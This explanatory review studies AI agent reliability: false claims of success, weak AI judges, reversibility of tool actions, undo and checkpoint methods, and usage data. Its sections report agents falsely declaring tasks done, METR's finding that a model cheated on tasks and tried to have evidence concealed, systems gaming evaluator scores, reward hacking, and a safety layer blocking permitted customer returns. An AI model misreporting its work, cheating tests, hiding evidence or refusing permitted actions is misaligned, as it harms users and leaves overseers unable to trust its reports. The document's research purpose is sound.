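Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents there finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents declared an outcome in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) they declared success. These counts exclude two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents do this. But the result does show that false success isn't just a product of Advani's word lists.

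When agents failed a task and declared an outcome, they falsely claimed success 88% of the time on AppWorld's easiest tasks and 70% of the time on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Many of the false claims followed a series of calls that only read information and could not have changed anything.

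### Why the telecom customers heard the truth more often

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tests, the simulated customer also has some control and can check the result independently. For example, if an agent says it has fixed a phone's data connection, the customer can try the phone and report that the connection still doesn't work. The agent then learns that the fix failed while it can still respond.

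Advani offers this as a hypothesis. The study has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from refunds and returns in other ways. The word lists probably don't explain the difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise only to 21%, less than half the share in the other two domains.

If the hypothesis is right, it explains much of the difference between draft images and agents. The user of an image generator can check the result even more directly than the telecom customer, because the picture they look at is the result. An airline could give its customers something similar, such as a confirmation page that shows the refund recorded in the payment system instead of repeating what the agent wrote.

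### Asking another AI to check

A company that can't read every conversation might ask a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether the agent succeeded. To compare judges, Advani used AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve." Suppose a judge gives every run a suspicion score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, with a tie counting as half:

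AUROC = P(false success scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes score 0.6 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one false and one real success, so the AUROC is 0.75. Hong and colleagues scored their malformed pictures much the same way, except that the two pictures in each pair came from the same prompt.

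Advani tested five judges with five kinds of instructions, such as to work through a checklist or to review the conversation turn by turn. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's final message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. GPT-4o never scored above 0.55. All five judges are older than the best models available in late 2026, which might do better.

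The judges seem to have given too much weight to confident wording. Advani compared their scores for false successes with their scores for admitted failures. A perfect judge would score the two alike, since the agent failed in both, and would get an AUROC of 0.5. The actual values ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, so the judges usually rated the false successes as less suspicious than the admitted failures.

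Much simpler programs did better. One counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learns which ones tend to accompany false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The detector can't check whether a refund exists, so it must be relying on patterns in what the agent says and does that go with failure. Those patterns vary between businesses. A detector trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.69, and needed about 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business to get back to 0.83.

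One of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the detector's advantage. When a reviewer checked the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the two test sets contained different shares of false successes. Half of the detector's flags were correct, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of its test set (50% × 10% ÷ 72%). For the judge, 58% of flags were correct, and the same calculation gives about 45%. At that rate, flagging one run in ten can't catch more than 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the detector's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is a fairer comparison.

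The AppWorld detection results are even weaker evidence. Advani reports 0.95 for the detector and 0.54 for the best judge, but this test contained only failures, half of which the agent admitted. A monitor could separate the two groups by checking whether the agent wrote "success" or "fail". A judge that correctly called every run a failure would have scored 0.5, so 0.54 doesn't show that the judges did badly.

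To check a refund, a program that looks up the payment would be more reliable than any of these readers. Advani recommends such direct checks when the stakes are high, and text detectors for choosing which other runs a person should review. If developers trained agents to avoid setting off the detector, it would become another proxy score, and its 0.83 would no longer apply.

### What a check of the final state can miss

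*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, points out that a final database snapshot can't show whether the agent revealed protected information during the call or reached the right result through a prohibited action. Its judge therefore compares the conversation with a log of every tool the agent used. This turned up 14 cases in which no tool result supported the agent's claim, four in which a tool result contradicted it, and nine in which the agent misstated the existing state of an account or announced something too early.

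Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that an earlier version of the customer-service test had scored as successes. An agent might skip a required identity check and still make the change the customer wanted. The database would look right, so a count of false successes leaves such runs out.

A worse problem arises when an agent interferes with the measurement. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained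 hidden information about the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The middle one is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

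The table also shows that the published figure would have been over 270 hours instead of 11.3 if METR hadn't noticed the cheating, because an automatic scorer records an undetected cheat as a success. For the same reason, any cheating that METR did miss makes even 11.3 hours too high. METR had access to the model's written reasoning, but to someone with only the final scores, the model would have appeared extremely capable, with no obvious reason for doubt.

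METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behavior was overt enough to detect, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have caught more dangerous tendencies. But METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less of this behavior, since they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have evidence of its misbehavior concealed. A lower count of incidents, like a clean test record, could mean only that people notice less. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

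### Training on what people approve of

Researchers saw an agent fool its evaluators long before agents wrote reports. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train simulated robots without writing down a goal. A person picks the better of two short clips. The system infers a reward function that would explain the person's choices, trains the robot to maximize it, and then shows the person new clips to compare. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

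The method also produced a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Evaluators judged the clips by sight, and from that angle the two behaviors looked alike. Training used no other information about whether the hand was holding anything. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth and choose the right clips. The fix worked because somebody had recognized the trick and because the missing information was something a person could see.

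In 2024, researchers reported that training language models on human approval had made their wrong answers more convincing. This resembles the process that worried Wentworth, in which training makes some failures harder to see instead of removing them. Someone watching a robot hand can check it from another angle, but a reader needs to know the subject or have some way to test the answer.

In a newer example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that looks for defects and explains its decisions. An automatic procedure repeatedly revised the system's instructions to raise an AI judge's scores for those explanations. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The procedure didn't change the model's parameters, so this kind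 of failure can occur without retraining. People can read the revised instructions and restore the old version, but they would first have to suspect a problem, and the higher score gave them no reason to suspect one.

Approval training worked for the backflip, which is easy to judge from a short clip. The risk is greater when evaluators see only part of the result, as they usually do when they rate an agent's summary of its own work.

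### Turning up guidance in a planner

None of the experiments above varied how hard the system pushed toward its target. Planners that use the same guidance formula are a closer counterpart to the image experiments. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on recordings of simulated robots. Given a robot's current state, the network generates a subgoal, a state the robot should try to reach within the next few steps. A separate controller then moves the robot toward it.

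The robot's final goal takes the place of the prompt, so a higher guidance scale pushes the subgoals harder toward that goal. The simulator records whether the robot reached its goal, so we can measure how stronger guidance affects actual performance.

The table shows results for a four-legged robot in a large maze and a robot arm that handles drawers, windows, buttons and blocks. "Valid" is the share of subgoals that were valid states, and "reached" is the share that were both valid and close to a state the controller reached.

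| Guidance scale | Maze: valid | Maze: reached | Maze: success | Arm: valid | Arm: reached | Arm: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 68.8% | 46.0% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 62.1% | 69.2% | 96.5% | 90.7% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 51.6% | 56.4% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 62.6% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 40.6% | 27.0% | 84.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% |

Moderate guidance raised success by 23 percentage points in the maze and 27 with the arm. At a scale of 10, the arm lost all of that gain, and the maze robot succeeded less often than at a scale of 1. The best setting also differed between the two tasks, so a developer couldn't have tuned the guidance on one and safely used it on the other.

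This is the same rise and fall that people see in guided images, but here the failure was much harder to see in the subgoals. In the maze, 96.9% of subgoals were still valid at a guidance scale of 10, when the robot failed 73% of the time, so someone checking them one by one would have found little wrong. A developer who chose the scale by the share of subgoals the robot reached would have picked 1, because that share fell steadily from the start, and would have lost the benefit of moderate guidance. Only the robot's success in reaching the final goal showed which setting was best.

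Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each subgoal was from the nearest state in the training data, which the image experiments in the previous sections didn't do. At a scale of 10, this distance had doubled for the robot arm but grown by only about a third in the maze. The maze result shows that a planner can fail badly while its individual subgoals stay fairly close to the training data.

Some tests bear on the critic's argument that plans for doing something new are rare by definition. Their training data contained only short trips, which the robot had to combine into a longer one. In the largest maze, a humanoid robot's success rate was 0% at a guidance scale of 1 and 35.2% with guidance tuned for the task. A simple moving point's success rate rose only from 0% to 1.2%. Guidance can therefore get a planner somewhat beyond the trips it has seen, at least when each part is familiar,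 but not reliably.

The planner's target was also a known location. Too much guidance damaged the plans even though the goal was correct, so these failures resemble oversaturated colors in images more than mistaken values. They were also easy to count, since a robot either reaches the goal or doesn't, and the researchers could easily restart the simulation.

### Guiding an agent with a learned score

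An agent that must work out what is valuable needs a learned score instead of a known location. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, guided simulated robots with a critic, a network trained to predict how much reward an action will eventually bring. They started from the same KL-regularized objective as in the first section and used the critic's prediction as the score. They compared their guidance to the classifier guidance used for images, although an image label's score has an upper limit and a predicted reward does not.

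Zhou and colleagues also found an agent version of the sampler errors that Bradley and Nakkiran described. In a one-dimensional example, they made the critic's score exactly right, so that it was highest at the best action. An existing method that follows the critic's gradient at actions that still contain noise ended up at the wrong action with all three guidance weights they tried. Their own method, which first estimates the finished action and takes the gradient there, reached the best action. Better sampling may therefore fix some failures of guided agents, just as Song and Lai reduced oversaturation without retraining the image model.

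### When a penalty can't keep out the bad policy

A penalty for leaving the learned prior is supposed to prevent overoptimization. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested this in five simulated environments, including glucose monitoring and pandemic mitigation, where the researchers knew both the true reward and the flawed one used for training. Without a penalty, the agent exploited the flawed reward in all five.

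The researchers tried two kinds of penalty. One compares the agent's actions with those of a base policy, the rule the agent followed before the new training. The other compares how often the two policies end up in each situation. The difference matters because an agent acts many times. A driver who steers slightly to the left at every moment makes nearly the same choices as before but ends up on a different road. In glucose monitoring and pandemic mitigation, agents trained with the penalty on actions did not achieve a higher true reward than the base policy at any penalty strength. An image generator's user judges one finished picture instead of a long series of actions, so they don't have this difficulty.

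Penalizing changes in the situations an agent reaches doesn't always work either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in small simulated worlds: a safe policy from before further training, one trained on the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. For each world, the researchers checked whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

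Suppose the safe policy earns 10 points on the flawed reward, the truly good policy earns 14, and the exploiting policy earns 20. The good policy is at a distance of 2 from the safe one, and the exploiting policy is at a distance of 3. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the good policy beats the safe one only if 14 − 2λ > 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the exploiting policy only if 14 − 2λ > 20 − 3λ, so λ must be above 6. No value satisfies both conditions. If the exploiting policy were at a distance of 8, any λ between 1 and 2 would work.

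When KL divergence was the distance measure, no suitable weight existed in any of the ten training runs for Tomato Watering or Rocks & Diamonds, two of the four worlds. In Absent Supervisor, one existed in all ten runs or in five, depending on how the agents chose their actions. The corresponding figures for Box Moving were zero and four.

Wahi argues on theoretical grounds that the distance from the starting behavior doesn't determine how badly a system exploits its score. The score may be wrong close to the starting behavior, and a system can also move far away in directions where the score is accurate. A developer with an image generator can try several guidance scales and keep the one whose pictures look best. In Tomato Watering, trying every penalty weight wouldn't have helped, and a developer who could see only the flawed reward would have ranked the exploiting policy first.

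## Recovery tests: which agent actions can be undone

When an agent makes a mistake, the people running it may have to reverse both what the agent believes and what it has done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats these as separate problems. An agent's internal state is the text it works from, including its instructions, notes and everything it has read. The people running it can restore an earlier state by deleting the text added since. The state of the world, such as files, bookings and bank balances, may be much harder to restore.

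Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world. Reading a file changes nothing. Deleting a newly created file exactly undoes its creation. Canceling a ticket compensates for booking it, but usually incurs a fee. It may be impossible to undo a settled payment or compensate for it.

If the user changes the instructions halfway through a job, and the new ones conflict with a ticket the agent has already booked, the agent will have to pay the cancellation fee however well it plans from then on. This follows from the definitions, and it means that only better tools or a different order of work, not a better model, can remove the fee.

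Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for limiting the waste. The agent goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action that it can't exactly undo, compensates for what came after, and continues from there. In simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, this gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. However, the simulated tools came with labels showing whether each action could be undone, and agents in real use often have no reliable labels.

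An agent's internal state can also be hard to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep memories between tasks. If such an agent stores a wrong fact and somebody later deletes it, the fact can survive in summaries and search indexes made from the original.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly:

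- Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The agent can write that state back with the permissions it already has, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent changes a price on a shop's website from $50 to $5. The shop's log records the old price, and the agent has permission to edit the page, so it can change the price back. This counts as restoration only if no customer saw the lower price first. If customers view the page at random times, twice an hour on average, the chance that nobody has seen the $5 price is 61% after fifteen minutes and less than 2% after two hours.

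Waghmare and Sufi used these requirements to define five classes. They then applied the classes to a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Sufi later reviewed a sample, and the last column shows how often Sufi's class for a tool matched the registry's.

| Class | What recovery is possible | Tools in registry | Same class in review |
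|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | 333 (62.1%) | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 (5.8%) | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | 18 (3.4%) | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) | 11 of 33 |
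| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | 115 (21.5%) | 30 of 34 |

Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. These are counts of tools, not of calls, and an agent might call a file reader a thousand times for every message it sends. A tool's class also starts from the broadest effect the tool can have, so a database tool that could erase everything starts in R4 even if an agent uses it to correct one phone number, unless a more specific rule covers that use.

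The classes don't measure harm. A compensable action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it, and an irreversible one, such as a polite reply to a customer, can be what the user wanted.

The registry's labels are drafts written with help from AI. In the review, Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 put the tool in a higher class and six in a lower one. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which made disagreements more common than they would be in a random sample. If we weight each class by its share of the registry, the share of matching ratings rises from 51% to about 74%.

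The disagreement was greatest for restorable tools, whose actions people might hope to reverse with an undo command. Sufi's review kept only one of the 31 in that class, moving 15 to R2 and 15 to R3 or R4. The differences partly reflect assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would have to reverse it. One coauthor's AI-assisted review can't settle which labels are right, but it suggests that distinguishing reading from publishing is much easier than deciding whether an undo will work.

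### When an undo erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested several of these undo methods. In one experiment, they saved a copy of a text file, let the agent edit the file, and sometimes had a colleague edit it afterward. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
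|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

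Suppose the agent puts a wrong figure in the second paragraph of a report, and a colleague then rewrites the fifth. If someone later notices the error and restores the copy saved before the agent's edit, this also erases the colleague's rewrite. A merge avoids this by comparing the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and reversing only what the agent changed. It can't resolve the conflict if the colleague has rewritten the same line.

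Detection delay therefore makes an edit harder to undo even when the backup is perfect. Suppose colleagues make three edits a day, and each has a 2% chance of touching a line that the agent changed. After one day, the chance that a merge can still remove the agent's edit cleanly is 0.98^3, or 94%. After sixty days and 180 edits, the chance is 0.98^180, or less than 3%. Restoring the saved copy would still work, but it would erase all 180 edits.

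The same thing happened in Git, a version-control system that records work as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes. Right after the agent made a commit, a command to step back one commit undid it. But if a contributor had since added another commit, the same command removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work wasn't lost.

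Git also produced an exception to the registry's labels, which listed commits as restorable. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, stepping back restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Waghmare and Sufi concluded that the label needs a condition.

Similar tests used SQLite, a small database program. Deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, unless the table numbered its rows automatically. In that case, deletion left behind an empty internal table, which most users would accept, so it counts as compensation rather than exact restoration. If someone had added a row to the agent's table, deleting the table erased that row too. This still met the standard for exact restoration because the database matched its original state. A recovery test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and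 that later work has survived.

The registry places the tool that changes database rows in R4, because each change becomes permanent once the tool finishes. But when the researchers saved a row's old value first, they could restore it without losing changes others had made to different rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the reversal left the newer value in place.

Even closing a browser tab could not always be fully undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

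The tests were small, with two to four invented examples of each situation, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to probe particular claims. The tests show ways an undo can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. The researchers also made the edits one at a time, so the tests don't cover a colleague typing while the undo runs.

### Going back to a checkpoint

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point in their work. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's text and the files in its working folder. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the text and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

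Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, an automated check reported the first requirement the work had failed. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
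| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue or return to a checkpoint (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair part of an astronomy software library and then run a program that cataloged image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken to test whether the library would reject them. The agent repaired the library but ran the program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. When it continued from there, it made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 restarts produced a complete solution. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs and finished the task.

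Zhuang and colleagues then disabled parts of the system. When a rewind restored the agent's text but not its files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% without any rewinding, presumably because the text no longer described the files. Restoring only the agent's internal state is the easy part of a rewind, but it can be worse than not rewinding at all.

Rewinding also couldn't rescue most runs that were already failing. Starting from 50 failed endpoints, agents that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue. The agents relied heavily on an automated check to notice failures, but an agent preparing a sales report usually has no program that can identify which requirement it missed.

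AgentRewind's more basic limit is that it restores only the files in the working folder. It can't withdraw a request the agent has sent over the network or reverse a change in an outside service.

### When a retry repeats the action

Restoring a checkpoint can even make outside effects worse. Suppose an agent pays a bill, runs into trouble, and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. Its text no longer mentions the payment, so the agent may pay again unless it recorded the payment in its note. Ding and colleagues describe research on this problem. After a restore, an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently, so the outside service treats them as new.

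An agent can make the same mistake without any checkpoint. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. In one example, an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops and the agent sees only an error. If it tries again, the customer pays twice.

Sah and colleagues ran each task with and without the lost confirmation, keeping everything else the same. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate in 53.3% of all trials. Most of these results come from two small Llama models, but larger commercial models showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

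One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. With keys, correct recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. But only three of the 12 test tasks used a service that checked the keys. Across all 12 tasks, recovery rose from 43% to 53%, and the uncertainty was too large to establish a general improvement. In five tasks where neither the service nor the database blocked repeats, retrying caused a duplicate in all 400 trials.

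A private log of its actions hardly helped the agent, because the log couldn't show whether the lost request had gone through. The agent needed a way to check the request's status with the service. With image generation, someone who repeats a request after losing the connection ends up, at worst, with an extra picture.

### Compensating step by step

Database engineers have long used a method called a saga for jobs they can't simply reverse. They divide the job into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to groups of agents. If the third step of a job fails, the system compensates for the second step and then the first.

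Suppose agents book a hotel, then a train, and then fail to get a flight. SagaLLM cancels the train and then the hotel. If the train company keeps $20 and the hotel keeps $30, the traveler loses $50 but isn't left with a hotel room in a city they can't reach. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out what a failure affects.

The drawback of this flexibility is that each step takes effect at once, where other people can see it. The hotel may have turned away another guest before the system cancels the room. Ding and colleagues add that the method assumes a compensating step exists, but some outside effects have none.

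Something also has to trigger compensation. A declined booking produces an error that the system can respond to, but an agent that falsely reports a refund produces no error. Chang and Geng add separate agents to check the work. These could help if they look up the refund itself, but the AI judges in Advani's study, which read the agent's conversation, often missed false claims of success.

STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs cloud services, takes a similar approach with a different trigger. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS groups repairs into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. STRATUS uses a score for the severity of the problem to decide whether to keep a transaction, and an undo agent can reverse the recorded actions. The score is a proxy, so damage that it doesn't measure won't trigger a reversal.

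*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, includes STRATUS among several methods for making agents more reliable. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from code repositories and test systems. The review found only one study of such applications in production.

### Checking before the agent acts

Kang and colleagues built POLAR to avoid the need for recovery. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches a handwritten list of tools for a sequence of steps that could undo the change. Each step has a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks any action whose undo sequence scores below 0.80.

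The researchers tested POLAR on tau2-bench, the customer-service test that Advani also used, with six models in three kinds of business. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail results were often worse, and the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. With that model, POLAR blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items, which customers may be entitled to do.

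The airline gains may not have come from judging reversibility. In a separate test with one model, a version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change because it had almost no usable undo steps gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. A weak agent may score better when it is prevented from making changes. Kang and colleagues say that they haven't shown an advantage over blanket refusal, and that task scores don't directly measure prevented harm.

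Zhuang and colleagues also had a small AI model check each action before it ran and block any it classified as unsafe. With this check, GPT-5.4 completed 34.1% of the engineering tasks, down from 62.2%. GPT-5.4 mini did about as well as before.

A check for reversibility can't distinguish a correct irreversible action from a wrong one, so a useful agent needs some way to get permission. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that agents act freely in R0, act and then notify someone in R1, ask in R2 unless a person has approved a budget, ask every time in R3, and never act on their own authority in R4. The researchers tested a policy of asking in R2 and above on 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. It produced 1,904 requests for approval, about 1.6 per run.

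They also calculated that only one of those requests would disappear if the system saved copies of private files before editing them. More than nine in ten runs involved airline, retail or telecom customers, and in those runs an agent mostly changes records that belong to a business. Backups would presumably eliminate more requests for an agent that mostly edits documents.

### How cheap an agent's retries could become

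Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state, and found that 27 (about 6%) provided any kind of rollback. That count includes systems that only correct their own records or compensate for a half-finished job. Fewer still could reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state was corrupted, or what resources it required. Many of the 435 were about storing and finding memories and had no particular reason to include rollback, so the 6% describes what researchers have worked on rather than what commercial products can do.

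When an agent works inside a folder, a programmer can already retry its work almost as easily as generating another image. The programmer can save a checkpoint, let the agent try, run the tests and restore the checkpoint if they fail, losing only time and the money spent on computing. This works because the files are private and a program can check whether an attempt is good.

Postponing is the most promising approach for actions that reach other people, and Zhai and colleagues mention it as one way to reduce unavoidable costs. An agent can write an email without sending it, prepare a payment without submitting it, and try out a database change on a copy. Until somebody approves the result, each attempt can be discarded like a draft image. After that, the outcome depends on how many bad drafts the checker catches, because the agent can't take back a sent email.

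Some actions can't be postponed, because the agent needs to see their results before it can continue. An agent negotiating a price has to make an offer to find out what the seller will accept. If the offer was a mistake, the agent can make another, but the seller already knows about the first.

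## Agents in use: activity data, production logs and incident reports

Recovery tests show which actions people can undo, but not how often agents in ordinary use take actions that people can't undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is one action, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude labeled each call after reading the instructions and conversation around it.

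By these labels, only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible (Anthropic's example is an email to a customer). About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and 73% had a person involved in some way. The irreversible share is far higher in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, but that is a share of tools, not calls.

### From one call to a whole job

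A share of 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in a single job. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a run of 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

Real calls aren't independent, because an agent tends to keep doing the same kind of work. Suppose one run in ten comes from an agent that writes to customers, 8% of the calls in those runs are irreversible, and the other runs contain no irreversible calls. The overall share is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of runs now include an irreversible call, and those runs average eight irreversible calls each.

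Anthropic's sampling method can mislead in the other direction, because it sampled calls rather than jobs, which gives long jobs more weight. If a coding agent edits and tests files 200 times to finish one job, and a customer-service agent finishes its job in four calls, one of them an irreversible email, then about 0.5% of the calls are irreversible but half the jobs include one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls in the sample, so the 0.8% figure may be a poor guide to an agent that answers customers.

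An irreversible call isn't necessarily a failure. Anthropic grouped similar calls and had Claude score each one for risk from 1 to 10. Calls in one group sent meeting reminders with little human direction. A reminder can't be unsent, but this group's average risk score was only 1.7. Calls in another group, which averaged 4.4, looked up patients' medical records and displayed them to whoever had asked. These calls don't change the records, but they can do lasting harm if the wrong person is asking.

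Anthropic counted irreversible calls but did not count how many of them were mistakes. The sample would contain about 80 permanent mistakes if one in a hundred of those 8,000 calls was wrong, and about one if the error rate was one in ten thousand.

The labels are also uncertain. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying conversations to correct them, although it checked the method against internal data where possible. It couldn't always tell whether an action was real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. All the calls went through Anthropic's models. Anthropic has no reliable way to link its customers' calls into sessions, so it judged each call separately. If an agent copied a customer list into a folder and later made the folder public, each step could look harmless on its own.

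### Who is watching

Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder work. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. It checked Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported that a call had no person involved. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

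Anthropic can study its own coding agent, Claude Code, in more detail because it can follow whole sessions. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

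Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step an agent takes to watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent that writes code, but it works less well for one that sends emails, which customers may read before the user interrupts.

Anthropic's percentages can't be combined to give the useful figure, which is the share of irreversible calls that a person approved in advance. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in the rest, about 2,200 of the 8,000 had nobody involved. The true number could be much lower, since a careful company may require approval for these calls, or higher, since companies usually automate customer emails to avoid reading each one.

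### Eight weeks of silent failures

Anthropic's data cover many agents but don't identify failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) closely examines failures in one system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac, keeps a store of notes, and sends its owner summaries and answers through messaging apps.

Wu documented 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026, in which the system failed for a while as all the automated indicators looked normal. Wu excluded crashes that set off an alarm. Wu reports that the failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days, although the study also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. Noticing a failure generally took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

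In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file. The surrounding software used it as a control file, and while it contained text, the owner's messages received blank replies. Emptying the file should have undone the change, but somebody first had to work out that the note was causing the blank replies.

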